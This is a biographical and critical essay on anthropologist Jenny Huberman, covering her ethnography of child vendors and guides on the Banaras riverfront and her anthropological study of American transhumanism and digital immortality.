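# Jenny Huberman: from tourism in Banaras to the anthropology of transhumanism

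## Who is Jenny Huberman, and how was she trained?

Jenny Huberman is a cultural anthropologist and professor at the University of Missouri–Kansas City (UMKC). In her first research, on tourism, she studied children who sold postcards and guided foreign visitors along the riverfront of Banaras, a Hindu pilgrimage city on the Ganges in northern India. She later studied transhumanists in the United States, who want to use science and technology to move beyond the limits of human biology. After that, she turned to the digital economy. Some of her work appears under the name Jennifer Huberman.

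People who read about transhumanism usually come across Huberman through the second of these projects. Philosophers, bioethicists, political scientists and scholars of religion had already written a great deal about the movement. Huberman (2023) observes in *Transhumanizm*, the Polish translation of her book on the subject, that much of what they wrote is about whether transhumanism is good or bad, right or wrong. She wanted to know what transhumanists believe, and how their ideas about death, the body and the family compare with those of people in other times and places. Anthropologists have long asked such questions about villages, castes and clans, and she was trained to answer them.

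### Boston and Chicago

Huberman earned a B.A. in anthropology from Boston University in 1994, then an M.A. (1999) and a Ph.D. (2006) in sociocultural anthropology from the University of Chicago, according to her UMKC faculty profile, *Jennifer Huberman*. Sociocultural anthropology is the study of how living people organize their lives and make sense of them. Other branches of anthropology deal with human evolution or ancient remains.

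Huberman (2012) writes in her first book, *Ambivalent Encounters*, that she got "hooked on anthropology" at Boston because of six teachers, including Terrence Deacon, Jane Guyer and Charles Lindholm. Lindholm's influence is the easiest to trace. He wrote a textbook on psychological anthropology, the study of how culture and individual minds shape each other. Huberman refers readers to it when she admits that many anthropologists distrust psychoanalysis, which she uses herself.

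She describes the intellectual environment at Chicago as "both rugged and robust", and thanks John Kelly and Tanya Luhrmann for their guidance there. Kelly has written mainly about Fiji and the descendants of the Indian laborers who settled there. Luhrmann is a psychological anthropologist who has studied English witches, American psychiatrists and evangelical Christians.

Huberman spent much of the seven years between her master's degree and her doctorate in India. She first went to Banaras as a graduate student, to study Hindi for nine months at the American Institute of Indian Studies. She returned in 2000 to begin twenty months of research, with grants from the same institute, Chicago's Committee on South Asian Studies, and the Fulbright-Hays Program, which funds American scholars' work abroad. Her dissertation, "Working and Playing Banaras", was about encounters with tourists and the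 business that had grown up around their visits. Before finishing it, she published an article from the same research in the journal *Childhood* in 2005.

### Ethnography

She spent those twenty months doing ethnography, which is research that describes a group's life based on long observation, conversation and interviews. Anthropologists also call the resulting book an ethnography. An ethnographer stays long enough to see what people do as well as what they say they do, and to learn which questions are worth asking.

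In Banaras, Huberman tape-recorded interviews and also relied on casual conversations that she joined or overheard. Sometimes she could write these down at once, but often she had to wait several hours, and then she jotted down key phrases to help her remember the rest. She interviewed tourists in English and local people in Hindi. Many of the locals also spoke Bhojpuri, a regional language in which she had no training, so she hired a teacher from Banaras to go through her transcripts and translations with her. This also taught her a good deal about the city's colloquial expressions and allusions. She gave everyone in the book a pseudonym.

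Children are especially hard to interview. Huberman cites the anthropologist Elizabeth Chin, who studied Black children's shopping habits in the United States and found that talkative kids gave one-word answers as soon as she tried to interview them. A researcher who depends on formal interviews will learn little from such children and may wrongly conclude that they have little to say. Spending months with them takes longer but avoids the problem.

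The method also has limitations. A conversation that a researcher reconstructs hours later from a few phrases is weaker evidence than a recording, and Huberman's material includes both. One person working mainly around one stretch of riverfront also cannot tell us how common something is across India. Ethnographies also become dated, and this book, published in 2012, describes encounters from 2000 and 2001. In return, readers get detail about how particular people dealt with one another and how they explained themselves when somebody had time to listen.

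### Teaching at Kansas City

By 2012 Huberman was an assistant professor of anthropology at UMKC. The publisher's page for *The Spirit of Digital Capitalism* (Huberman 2022) lists her as a professor. UMKC gives her fields as economic anthropology, transhumanism and the anthropology of death. She teaches Worlds of Work, The Consumer Society, The Living Dead and The Social Life of Things, as well as introductory cultural anthropology and a course on emotion and identity. Another course, Writing Culture, is for students who want to learn how to write an ethnography.

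Two of these titles come from well-known 1986 anthropology books that she cites in her first book. *The Social Life of Things*, edited by Arjun Appadurai, is about how goods acquire value as they pass between people. *Writing Culture*, edited by James Clifford and George Marcus, made anthropologists more self-conscious about how they turn other people's lives into text. Work and consumption were central to her research in Banaras, where children earned money from visitors who often wanted more than a souvenir. The Living Dead fits her later interest in death in the digital age. Huberman has published several chapters and articles on that subject, and the work led her by accident to the transhumanists.

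Teaching seems to matter more to Huberman's research than to that of many academics. In the acknowledgments to the transhumanism book, she calls her students the most important people she talked to while writing it, and the introductory course gave her a way into the subject. She likes to tell students that only their imagination limits what an anthropologist can study.

### Three books

Huberman has published three books, each with a different academic press:

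- *Ambivalent Encounters: Childhood, Tourism, and Social Change in Banaras, India* (Rutgers University Press, 2012), on the riverfront children and the strong, conflicting feelings they aroused in tourists and locals.
- *Transhumanism: From Ancestors to Avatars* (Cambridge University Press, December 2020), on the values and visions of American transhumanists.
- *The Spirit of Digital Capitalism* (Polity, September 2022), on how business leaders justify digital capitalism, an economy in which profit depends heavily on digital platforms and the data and unpaid work they collect.

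The second book carries a 2021 copyright date, so some reviewers and libraries give that year. In it, Huberman (2020) studies the transhumanist movement and introduces students to cultural anthropology. Its chapters compare transhumanist ideas about immortality, the good life, the self, the body, kinship and the economy with those of other societies. Tomasz Sieczkowski's Polish translation appeared in Łódź in 2023.

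Dürr (2022), in *Jenny Huberman. Transhumanism. From Ancestors to Avatars*, reviewed the book for *Philosophy, Theology and the Sciences*. Bialecki (2024), in *Huberman, Jennifer. Transhumanism*, a review in the *Journal of the Royal Anthropological Institute*, praised it as a solid teaching text and as a corrective to "the temptation to take transhumanism at its word". On Bialecki's reading, the movement that transhumanists present as a way out of the human condition is arguably one more example of it. Huberman was early to a subject on which anthropologists had once written very little, but by the time of the review there had been what Bialecki called a relative explosion of monographs.

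### Cultural relativism, and why she applied it to transhumanists

Cultural relativism is the anthropologist's practice of understanding beliefs in their own setting before judging them. It does not require believing that all beliefs are equally true or that every custom is harmless. An anthropologist who studies a witchcraft accusation wants to know what it means to the people involved, who accuses whom, and what happens next, which are separate questions from whether witches exist.

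Huberman noticed that scholars had not extended this courtesy to transhumanists. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama called transhumanism the most dangerous idea in the world. The philosopher Gary Elkins argued that transhumanists misunderstand human nature because they suppose that a human being is only information. Huberman replied that most anthropologists would find it peculiar if a colleague set out to prove that the Nuer, cattle herders of South Sudan, or the Ilongot of the northern Philippines had a "flawed" idea of human nature, and asked why transhumanists should be treated differently.

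An obvious objection is that the Nuer never proposed to redesign the species. Transhumanists do, and some of them are prominent scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs with the means to try. Huberman accepts that they have this power, and suspects that it partly explains why scholars are anxious and find detachment difficult. She also agrees that social scientists should help to debate the future instead of leaving it to states, corporations and technologists. But she wants analysis to come before criticism. Anthropologists have recorded many interventions that failed because the people behind them were quicker to criticize than to analyze, and she thinks critics of transhumanism risk the same mistake. This seems right, though it leaves open how much understanding is enough before criticism can start.

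### What transhumanists want

Transhumanism is the movement that wants to use science and technology to overcome the limits of human biology. In Huberman's account it grew into an important social movement over the three decades or so before she wrote. Its projects include:

- extending healthy life radically
- colonizing space
- building robots with the full range of human mental abilities
- abolishing unhappiness
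- modifying the body
- mind cloning, the proposed copying of a person's mind into software so that it outlives the body

Some transhumanists define technology broadly. Max More, a philosopher prominent in the movement, includes psychological techniques and the design of organizations, economies and policies, as well as machines and drugs.

All this might produce a posthuman. Huberman takes her definition from another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, who defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity. Such a capacity is a general ability that greatly exceeds the most that any present-day human could reach without new technological means. Bostrom considers capacities in three areas: healthy lifespan, cognition and emotion.

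One such capacity is enough to meet the definition. A person who stayed healthy for five hundred years would qualify, even with an ordinary memory and ordinary moods. So would someone with a normal lifespan and a vastly superior intellect. The definition does not require a robot body or a mind in software, although some transhumanists hope for both.

Anthropologists also use "posthuman" in a different sense, for research that treats animals, plants and objects as participants in social life. Huberman says in her introduction that this approach could be useful for understanding transhumanism, but she chose to draw on older anthropology instead, reasoning that knowledge of the past helps people recognize when something that looks new is not. When she writes "posthuman", she nearly always means what the transhumanists mean.

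Huberman's book also limits its claims to transhumanists in the United States. She accepts a warning from the anthropologist Anya Bernstein, who has studied Russian futurists, that American techno-utopianism has its own intellectual and cultural history and does not represent transhumanism everywhere.

### Boredom, and a second training

Huberman's UMKC profile is out of date. It still describes her 2022 book as forthcoming and lists boredom as a topic she plans to explore. She has since published an article on it, "Boredom in the age of COVID-19: the unsettling dis-ease of late modern life", in the *Journal of Psychosocial Studies*.

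In a short April post on the same subject, Huberman (2023) starts with the lockdowns, which left millions of people with too much time. She compares their boredom to what anthropologists call social death, the exclusion felt by people who lack the means to take part in the life around them. As evidence, she notes that most of the remedies people chose, such as meeting on Zoom, holding parties in their driveways and singing from balconies, were attempts to reach other people.

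But Huberman thinks the pandemic only aggravated an existing problem. Psychoanalysts have observed that bored people are almost always unable to fantasize, or to turn inward for stimulation, and they trace this to conflicts within the mind. Huberman asks what the economy contributes. Technology companies profit when people keep using their devices, so they design products that are hard to put down. People then lose the habit of daydreaming, come to find empty moments threatening, and fill them with more technology. She concludes that digital capitalism produces the boredom that technology companies promise to relieve.

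The argument is plausible, but the post offers little evidence for it. Huberman quotes the social scientists Luke Fernandez and Susan Matt, who report that Americans have become much less tolerant of dullness over the past century. They cite an experiment in which people preferred giving themselves electric shocks to sitting alone with their thoughts. The experiment does not show that phones are to blame, because no one ran it a century ago for comparison. The claim that tolerance has changed depends on Fernandez and Matt's reading of how earlier Americans felt about tedium. Huberman attributes the change to digital capitalism mostly by reasoning about what the companies stand to gain.

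According to her author's note to the post, by 2023 she was also an associate academic candidate at the Greater Kansas City Psychoanalytic Institute, which is not in her university profile. She had already used the ideas of the psychoanalyst Melanie Klein in her first book to explain why tourists in Banaras reacted so strongly to the children who approached them.

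## What did she find among the children working on the Banaras riverfront?

Huberman was indoors at Hindi classes for most of the day, so in the late afternoon she walked on the ghats, the broad stone landings along the Ganges. Children kept stopping her to sell her postcards. After a few weeks they gave up on her as a customer and began bringing her letters from foreigners, which she read and helped them answer. Most of the writers had known the children for only a few days. An Italian woman named Arienne wrote to a boy Huberman calls Pramod that she wanted them to be like family. She offered to help get him into school and signed the letter as his sister.

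Other tourists couldn't stand the same children, and told Huberman that they were not really children but little adults who cared about money. People in Banaras disagreed just as sharply, though she had expected them to be calmer about it. Some admired the children for supporting their families, while others thought foreign money was ruining them. Huberman wanted to know why a few dozen young postcard sellers aroused such strong and opposite feelings, and how the children themselves understood their work.

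She had once overreacted on the ghats herself. On her first visit, in 1995, she complained to some boatmen and guides that people in India only wanted tourists' money. They answered that she came from a rich country and they had to earn money to eat. She ran off in tears. When she came back two years later, the men remembered her, and she was embarrassed but delighted.

### The ghat and the people on it

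For her main research, Huberman rented three rooms in a guest house a minute's walk from Dasashwamedh, which tourists call the Main Ghat. In the tourist season, from October to April, between twenty and thirty children usually worked there without licenses, most of them between seven and fourteen. They sold postcards, colored powders and diyas, small lamps that float on the river. Boys also worked as guides, and shops and hotels paid them a commission for each customer they brought. Most of the people she knew there belonged to the Mallah, or boatman, caste, and many of the families lived in a single room.

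She taped 63 interviews with tourists and 35 with local people. The tourists were mostly backpackers in their twenties and early thirties who stayed for up to two weeks. She left out organized tour groups because their leaders hurried them onto boats before they had much contact with the children. Her findings therefore apply to people who lingered on the ghat, many of whom had come to India hoping to meet Indians. She also writes about "Western tourists" as if they were all alike. She accepts that critics may call this essentialism, or treating a varied group as if it had a single nature, but says the similarity of the tourists' reactions was what first interested her.

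Some of the children brought customers to Huberman for interviews, hoping that she, as a resident American, would vouch for them. Tourists would then ask her whether a child really needed 10,000 rupees for school fees, and she pleaded ignorance even when she knew the story was false. This kept the children's trust and protected their income, but it also involved her, in a small way, in the transactions she was studying.

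Nobody knew exactly how much the children earned. Anjali, who was fourteen, and her two younger sisters made 50 to 75 rupees, or somewhat more than a dollar, on an average day selling tea. People said Pramod regularly made 300 or 400 rupees a day from peddling alone, though he never told Huberman the real figure. If the rumors were true, a twelve-year-old could earn within a week what most boatmen said they earned in a month, which was little more than $30 or $40.

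### Innocents, entrepreneurs and beggars

Huberman starts by explaining the tourists' reactions through the ideas about childhood they brought with them. Peter, a 51-year-old repairman from England, bought tea for a boy on the ghat. The boy spent his own two rupees on four biscuits, gave one to Peter, ate one, passed one to a monkey and broke up the last one for some puppies. Peter was sure a Western child would have kept the money secret and bought sweets. Huberman connects this view to the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau and the Romantic belief that people are good until civilization spoils them.

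Other tourists thought more like John Locke, who compared a child's mind to a blank sheet. They preferred a child as a guide because they thought they could steer him. Jorgen, a Dutch computer network designer, said openly that a boy would be easier to control than a man.

Calling a child a little adult could be an insult or a compliment. Mike, an engineer from California, compared the young salesmen to overachieving American students and thought they were learning a profession. Most of the children lived with relatives, and neighbors on the ghat kept an eye on them, but Chris, from Montreal, was convinced that a master took their money and wondered whether he should have bought anything. The children lost sales because of this mistaken belief.

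Eight-year-old Priya got nearly all of these reactions. She repeatedly asked tourists to buy postcards, pulled at their clothes and stood in their way. Her father sold peanuts nearby, drank, and took almost everything she earned. One American called her hardened. Another thought she was five and wondered what could make such a small child so "heavy". An Australian also found her disturbing but bought postcards because he felt sorry for her.

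These ideas help explain the words tourists used, but not why Marion, a grown woman, cried over a boy who changed his mind about a sightseeing trip.

### The wish to be more than a customer

Marion, a political organizer from California in her fifties, met Pramod and an older boy, Harsha, on a bad first day in Banaras. They took her out on the river at sunset. When she showed them family photographs, they argued over who would keep her picture, and she took this as proof that they were interested in her. She already kept a list of presents to buy for people she had met in India, and she added the boys to it. The next day they told her that she was only paying 100 rupees and another customer would pay 500. They also said they needed money for kite string, and Huberman later found her weeping in the street.

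Jacqueline, a French teacher, had a similar disappointment with Pramod. She arranged to go boating with him and brought him chocolates from home because he had been nice and had not asked for money. He didn't turn up, so she ate them herself. She told Huberman that tourists "consume relationships" and need Indians more than Indians need them.

Huberman agrees with the common view among scholars of tourism that travelers are looking for authenticity, a real India behind the one arranged for visitors. But she thinks many of these tourists also wanted Indians to discover them. They complained about being "walking dollar signs", and felt less that way when a child seemed interested in them. She calls this the touristic turn inward, and sees it as a response to the spread of commerce into travel and much else. She had made part of the argument in a 2009 essay, "Shopping for People or Shopping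 for People?"

The interviews are good evidence of what these tourists wanted, but her claim that travelers have changed is harder to establish. Her evidence about the past comes from colonial travel books, old guidebooks and the memories of a few people, including Peter, who first came in 1974. Colonial visitors looked at the city from boats and carried letters of introduction, but few would have had much chance to befriend a postcard seller even if they had wanted to.

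Not every visitor needed the illusion that money didn't matter. When Mohan, another of the boys, said he would guide Jorgen for friendship and not for pay, Jorgen realized at once that this would cost him more in the end. He was comfortable with that, and extended his stay from a few days to over a week.

### Klein's theory and the case of Usha

Huberman thinks an unconscious process was also involved, and she uses Melanie Klein's ideas to explain it. Klein held that a baby cannot at first understand that the mother who feeds it and the mother who frustrates it are the same person. It imagines one wholly good figure and one wholly bad one, which Klein called splitting. The baby exaggerates the good figure's goodness (idealization) and shuts out anything that contradicts it (denial). It also fears that the bad figure wants to harm it, which Klein called persecutory anxiety. Later the child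 comes to see a "whole object", a person with good and bad qualities. It then feels guilty for having hated someone it also loves, and wants to make amends. Klein believed that adults under strain fall back on the earlier, split way of seeing people.

According to Huberman, tourists in Banaras felt this kind of strain. They felt guilty about being rich among poor people, but also hounded. A tourist who saw a child as purely innocent, or as no child at all, did not have to deal with both feelings at once.

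Huberman's fullest example is Usha, a 23-year-old German who had come to India for spiritual enlightenment and lived across the hall from her. Usha had stayed in the city for over a month to look after a holy man with a broken foot. One evening Usha asked why Huberman had never interviewed her, and they talked for two hours.

Usha began with her first days on the ghats, when a sweet little boy would ask her to buy postcards and she felt that she couldn't be harsh with him. As more children came, she tried looking straight ahead and wearing headphones, and then she learned to tell them to go away. Sometimes she took a child by the neck and pushed him aside, gently, she said. When Huberman asked what the children thought of tourists, Usha burst out that they hated tourists and thought them fat, stupid and good only for money. Huberman considers whether Usha was projecting her own contempt for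 tourists, herself included, onto the children, but adds that Usha also experienced them as a real threat.

Later in the interview, Usha compared the children to flies. She could be kind to one, two or three of them. When ten surrounded her, she felt afraid and angry, wanted only to be left in peace, and forgot that they were children. After she yelled at them, she felt bad and saw them as poor children again. She went through this cycle several times as she talked.

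Huberman concludes that tourists like Usha stopped seeing the children as children because this made it more comfortable to turn them away. In her view, the tourists' harshness did not result from mistaking the children for something else.

This is difficult to test with interviews because people cannot report an unconscious defense. The listener has to infer it from contradictions, slips of the tongue, or emotion that seems out of proportion. Huberman taped her interviews partly so that she could listen again for signs she had missed. Her best evidence is the way Usha swung between tenderness and rage in a quiet room with no children present.

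But Usha knew that she had forgotten, when it had happened, and that she regretted it. Much of her story would fit a simpler explanation, that people in a crowd lose their temper and are sorry afterward. Her fear came before the forgetting, as Klein would predict, but most of her guilt came after it. This makes the case a stronger example of defense against feeling persecuted than of defense against guilt.

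Huberman calls her interview with Usha one of her more memorable ones, but she doesn't count how many of the 63 interviews contained similar swings. Ross, an American music student, told her that complaining about these children caring only about business was like going to someone's workplace and asking why they weren't playful. Klein's theory can also explain Ross, as a man who saw whole objects, and it is hard to think of anything a tourist could have said that would count against it. The theory probably helps explain Usha's reaction, but Huberman's broader claim that psychodynamics determined how people treated children as much as social forces did is more than her interviews can support.

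### What worried the neighbors

People who lived near the ghat also sorted the children into good and bad, but Huberman explains their reactions differently. India's economy had been opening up since the 1980s, and people in Banaras blamed foreign influence for greed, selfishness and the loss of old values. Children who earned foreign money gave them a concrete example to argue about.

The good child was usually a girl. Malika started selling postcards when she was about eight, after her father fell off a ladder drunk and broke his leg. Her mother, Sharmila, had never worked outside the home and cried all the way to the ghat on her first day selling garlands. Malika set up the stall for her, consoled her, then left to do her own selling. Sharmila said no son would have done as much.

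The children considered bad were usually boys with money. Lalu Chacha, one of the first guides at Dasashwamedh, complained that boys who earned from tourists came home and demanded food at once, and that their parents hurried to serve them, which upset the order of seniority. In another case, Mohan was having his feet massaged by a Canadian tourist in a silk shop when the owner, Ganesh, angrily told him to stop behaving shamelessly in a home. The shop was a room in Ganesh's family house, but it was also a business that depended on boys like Mohan to keep customers happy, so it was not obvious whether the manners of a home or a business applied.

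Some of the critics had a personal stake in the matter. Diraj, an older guide, said that boys were becoming sharper than their fathers because this was the Kali Yuga, the degenerate last age in Hindu cosmology. He also admitted that he found it harder to earn because tourists trusted the younger boys more, since they were cute.

Huberman describes residents' reactions as less personal than tourists', but Vinod doesn't fit this easily. He had grown up guiding foreigners, had only a high school education, and told her that he sometimes wanted to hit tourists who gave children money, because the same thing had happened to him. If Usha's anger and private history call for a psychoanalytic reading, it isn't clear why Vinod's don't.

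### Earning, spending and saving

The children had rules for their trade. A seller was supposed to keep to one stretch of the ghat and one kind of product, and to leave other people's customers alone. They explained that everyone had a right to earn. Huberman noticed that the rules resembled those the anthropologist Assa Doron had described among the boatmen, though the children broke theirs more often. Sanju, a tall fifteen-year-old, enforced the children's rules by threatening smaller boys and taking their goods. Jay, who was twelve, suspected that older boys liked the rules because they held back younger and cuter rivals.

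The children could also act together. When shopkeepers refused to pay a boy his commission, the others threatened to stop bringing customers until he was paid. They had less power over the police. Unlicensed guiding was illegal, and boys described being beaten by the police and regularly paying them off.

Selling required some insight into tourists. Ten-year-old Dipesh would ask visitors how many people had already invited them to a shop, suggest a thousand, and introduce himself as number 1,001. Anita once put her whole basket of lamps in a tourist's lap and told him to sell them for her, and he did. Guides often refused a fee at first. They could afford to because the shops paid them, and a happy tourist usually gave more later. "Without asking you will get pearls," said Jaggu, Mohan's younger brother. Huberman calls this emotional labor, sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for work that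 involves managing feelings to suit a customer.

Some of this was sincere. Boys complained that foreigners went home and forgot them, and often ended their letters by asking not to be forgotten. Being remembered was good for business, because new tourists arrived asking for a boy by name, but the boys were also proud of being known abroad.

Girls and boys had quite different working lives:

| | Girls | Boys |
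|---|---|---|
| Work | Lamps, postcards and tea, almost always on the riverfront | Selling, then guiding and commissions around the city |
| Reason they gave | Troubles at home | Helping the family, but also fun, freedom and fame |
| Money | Mostly to their parents | Part to the family, much of the rest on films, food, clothes, gambling and friends |
| End of the work | Usually at twelve or thirteen, when families began to fear for their reputations | No fixed age, though looking less cute made it harder |

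The girls were thrifty partly because adults watched them closely and there was little to buy on the ghat except snacks. Thrift also helped them answer boys who accused them of working for jewelry and makeup, since a girl who handed over her earnings could say that she was there only because her family needed her. Boys treated their friends to keep them as allies. Giving money at home mattered to boys too, sometimes for unhappy reasons. Pramod, whose parents were dead, said that he would have an aunt as long as he was making money.

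### Why she doubts "children's culture"

Like many researchers, Huberman wants to take children seriously and not treat them as unfinished adults, as older work often did. But she doubts that the concept of children's culture, which some of these researchers use, is much help, because it suggests a realm sealed off from adult society. The term refers to the meanings and customs that children make among themselves. The folklorists Iona and Peter Opie, who collected the games and rhymes of British schoolchildren, are the classic example of researchers who study it.

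Adult social rules shaped even the children's play on the ghat. One afternoon some girls built a shrine out of mud, and Anita, a boatman's daughter, played the priest. Passing adults asked how she could be a priest when she ate chicken and fish, a reminder of her caste. She waved the remarks away, went on with the ceremony and handed out the offerings. For an hour the girls reversed the caste order, though their game depended on it. Boys observed adult rules of seniority too. Jaggu was friends with Pramod but could not join him on a picnic if Mohan was going, because an older brother can't relax in front of a younger one.

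This is good evidence about Dasashwamedh, where children worked all day among customers, relatives and police, but weaker evidence against the idea of children's culture in general. The Opies mostly studied games that children played when adults were not around, and children on a busy riverfront had few chances to get away from adults.

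## How did she come to study transhumanism?

After her research in Banaras, Huberman began to write about how people mourn in the digital age. She says in *Transhumanism* that she found her next subject by chance during this work, when she came across a book about copying people's minds into software.

### Writing to the dead

This work led to "Dearly Departed: Communicating with the Dead in the Digital Age", an article she published in the anthropology journal *Social Analysis* in 2017. It is about ForeverMissed.com, where people set up memorial pages for someone who has died. Huberman asks why the bereaved increasingly use such pages instead of the traditional obituary. An obituary is usually finished once a newspaper prints it, but mourners can keep returning to a memorial page and adding to it. Drawing on the media theorist José van Dijck, she argues that people use the pages to communicate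 as well as to commemorate, keeping up a relationship with the dead person and connecting with other mourners. She also suggests that these changes might signal new forms of consciousness, and describes the internet as a "techno-spiritual system".

The point about communication is convincing, but the one about consciousness is harder to accept. People talked to the dead at gravesides and wrote them letters long before the internet. The website may have changed who can read the messages more than it changed the wish to send them.

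On a memorial page, the dead don't answer. The book that Huberman came across was about making it possible for them to do so.

### Rothblatt's proposal

Martine Rothblatt is an American entrepreneur who founded a satellite radio company and a biotechnology company. In *Virtually Human*, published in September 2014, she proposes mind cloning. A person would first build a "mindfile", a digital record of their life that includes photographs, messages and videos. Software that Rothblatt calls "mindware" would then use the mindfile to reconstruct how that person thinks, feels and remembers. Rothblatt believes the resulting mindclone would be conscious and would be the same person in a second form. It would live alongside the original and continue living after the original's body died.

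Many people already produce much of a mindfile without trying, so the hard part is the mindware. Rothblatt expected conscious digital clones within a few decades. In *Would You Clone Your Mind to Live Forever?*, a reviewer for The Escapist called Rothblatt's book more philosophy than science.

The proposal also depends on a disputed idea of what a person is. Farman (2022), another anthropologist who studies the movement, writes in the encyclopedia entry *Transhumanism* that transhumanists believe the mind is reducible to information, which they consider more fundamental than the chemistry of the brain. If they are right, it would make sense to try to move a mind from a brain to a computer, though this might be very difficult; otherwise, a mindclone could imitate a dead woman perfectly without bringing her back to life.

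The family life this argument implied alarmed Huberman more than the argument itself. She asked herself whether she really wanted her great-great-grandmother's avatar to join her for Thanksgiving dinner, or conscious robots to care for her grandparents. Rothblatt also expected digital beings, which she calls "bemans", to stage civil rights movements and win the same status as flesh-and-blood humans. Huberman found this vision utterly alien and "kind of horrifying". She would read a few pages, put the book down and blurt out, "This is completely crazy!"

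This reaction bothered her because she taught students every semester to understand other people's beliefs and was now struggling to do it herself. She describes this as difficulty keeping her "anthropology hat" on. She now thinks her hostility was part of what attracted her to the subject, because it gave her a challenge.

In 2018 she published a second article, "Immortality Transformed: Mind Cloning, Transhumanism, and the Quest for Digital Immortality", in the journal *Mortality*. In "Ancestors and Avatars: Immortality Transformed", the second chapter of the 2020 book, she returns to the subject and compares mind cloning with the making of ancestors, the practices by which people in many societies give their dead a continuing place among the living. She asks what makes a particular kind of immortality conceivable and desirable, what people have to do to achieve it, and why it means something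 to them. She can investigate these questions without deciding whether a mindclone would be conscious.

The chapter's notes refer to Robert Lifton and Eric Olson, who thought the fear of death was really a fear of being cut off from the life that goes on beyond oneself. They warned against confusing this fear with a denial that death is real. Someone who writes to a dead parent on ForeverMissed, or saves files for a future mindclone, may know perfectly well that people die. Some writers on digital immortality are less careful about the difference. *Strategies for Colonizing Death* (2025), an essay from the philosophy department of Spain's distance-learning university, treats the digital immortality industry and transhumanist plans for longer life as two forms of the same cultural denial of death.

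### From a course to a book

As Huberman read more, she noticed that transhumanists wanted to remake the person, the body, kinship, politics, the physical environment and cosmology, which is a people's picture of the universe and their place in it. Anthropologists had traditionally studied these subjects, and she had organized her introductory course around them. She could therefore ask about transhumanists what she already asked in class about everyone else, namely how their ideas compared with those of people in other times and places. Most of the chapters pair a transhumanist proposal with something that anthropologists already knew about:

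| Subject | What transhumanists propose | What Huberman compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Mindclones that outlive the body | The making of ancestors |
| The good life | Using biotechnology to replace suffering with lasting happiness | Studies of happiness in different societies |
| The body | Freedom for individuals to alter themselves as they wish | Terence Turner's work on the Kayapo of Brazil, who mark social position on the skin |
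| The self | A future with powerful persons who are not human | Irving Hallowell's work on the Ojibwa of North America, who recognized "other-than-human" persons |
| Kinship | Digital offspring, robot companions, and children with several genetic parents | American kinship in the twentieth century |
| The economy | An end to scarcity | Hunter-gatherers who own little but, on some accounts, lack little that they want |

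Many of the things in the middle column don't exist yet. To study them anyway, Huberman uses the idea of the technological imagination, the way people picture the future through technology. She takes it partly from Anne Balsamo, who argues that people first produce the future in their imaginations. Even a far-fetched vision can influence what people build if it circulates widely enough, so Huberman doesn't need to predict which of these technologies will work.

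### Back to the future

Huberman calls her use of older anthropology a "back to the future" approach and admits that it is "woefully unfashionable". She also sees a paradox in returning to the past to study a movement devoted to transcendence. In a note, she quotes the anthropologist Richard Wilk, who complained that anthropologists had in effect killed and buried their intellectual ancestors by pushing students toward the latest theory.

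Huberman could have chosen a newer theory. Posthuman anthropologists are interested in animals, plants and objects, while other anthropologists write about cyborgs and the mixing of people and machines. Others follow the "new materialism" of Jane Bennett, who attributes a kind of agency to matter itself. Huberman looks forward to seeing others apply these theories to transhumanism, but she doesn't think newer theories are necessarily more valuable. The older work also suited a book meant to introduce students to anthropology. As Huberman (2020) explains in the summary of her *Introduction*, she wanted to relate transhumanism to the discipline's longstanding concerns.

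Her first chapter shows how this works. In 1956 Anthony Wallace defined a revitalization movement as a deliberate, organized effort by members of a society to build a more satisfying culture. He counted early Buddhism and the French Revolution as examples, and thought such movements arose in periods of social stress and passed through six phases. Huberman lists the objections that societies are rarely as stable as Wallace supposed, that movements are often less planned, and that the phases do not always come in order. She applies his model to transhumanism anyway, because she thinks the places where it doesn't fit are as instructive as the places where it does.

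This is a reasonable way to use an old model, but the comparison can hardly fail, because she learns something whether she finds a likeness or a difference. It also gives less reason to think the older theories were the better choice. Transhumanists expect software and robots to become members of society, and a theory that already treats objects as participants might have been more useful for studying that expectation.

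### The case against waiting

Huberman found that most scholars of transhumanism had reacted as she first did, and she complained that they judged the movement before understanding it. The critics' own arguments make this complaint easier to assess, and Fukuyama's is the best known.

Fukuyama called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea in 2004, when the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked a group of thinkers to warn about destructive ideas. He worried about equality. Liberal societies give everyone the same rights because they assume that people share a human essence that matters more than differences in color, beauty or intelligence. He asked what rights people would claim if they turned themselves into something superior, and what would happen to those left behind. He also thought that human virtues and faults were too closely connected to remove the faults safely, and that people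 who never felt jealousy, for example, would never feel love either.

Huberman quotes Fukuyama's famous phrase in her introduction but doesn't discuss his reasons for it. Her endnote cites an anthology edited by two transhumanists, Max More and Natasha Vita-More, as the source of the phrase, and the bibliography of her 2020 book has no entry for Fukuyama. Leaving out his reasons matters because his argument is mostly about what would happen if transhumanists succeeded, so someone could understand their beliefs thoroughly and sympathetically and still share his worry about equality.

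Her complaint works better against Elkins's objection that people are more than information. Anthropologists such as Farman have asked why transhumanists believe people are only information, and how brain science and computing contributed to that belief, instead of trying to correct it. The answer would tell us something about American society even if Elkins were right. But anyone counting on a mindclone to survive death also needs to know whether he is right.

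The best evidence for understanding transhumanists before criticizing them comes from David Valentine, an anthropologist who studied entrepreneurs in the commercial space industry. Many of them identify with transhumanism and want to establish human settlements beyond Earth. Valentine concluded that the promise of a transformed human future underlay their work, although critical social scientists were tempted to treat it as an excuse for seeking new markets and profits. If he is right, a critic who accuses the entrepreneurs only of greed has misunderstood them, and is unlikely to change their minds or predict what they will do.

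Waiting also has a downside, which depends on how fast the movement is changing things. John Cabot University's *Overcoming the Biological Limits of Humanity* (2025) reports that the transhumanist philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, who teaches there, considers transhumanism a political and cultural shift that is already reshaping global society. Huberman likewise writes that transhumanist projects are already remaking the world. The more seriously one takes these claims, the less sense it makes to put off criticism until the analysis is complete. In practice, analysis and criticism can proceed together, and a critic of a particular project needs to understand only that project.

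Huberman remained uneasy too. She dedicated the book in part to her students, with the words "May there always be a place for humanity in your future."

### Conventions, emails and a great deal of reading

Huberman met transhumanists at conventions and interviewed them, rather than living among them as she had lived beside the ghats for twenty months. She and Michelle Smirnova, a colleague at UMKC, won a grant to attend the BDYHAX conventions in Austin, Texas, in 2018 and 2019. BDYHAX is a gathering for body hackers, people who alter their own bodies with implants and other devices, often outside medical institutions. The two researchers interviewed over forty people associated with body hacking and do-it-yourself transhumanism. Huberman also talked at length over Skype with transhumanists she had met at conventions and other gatherings.

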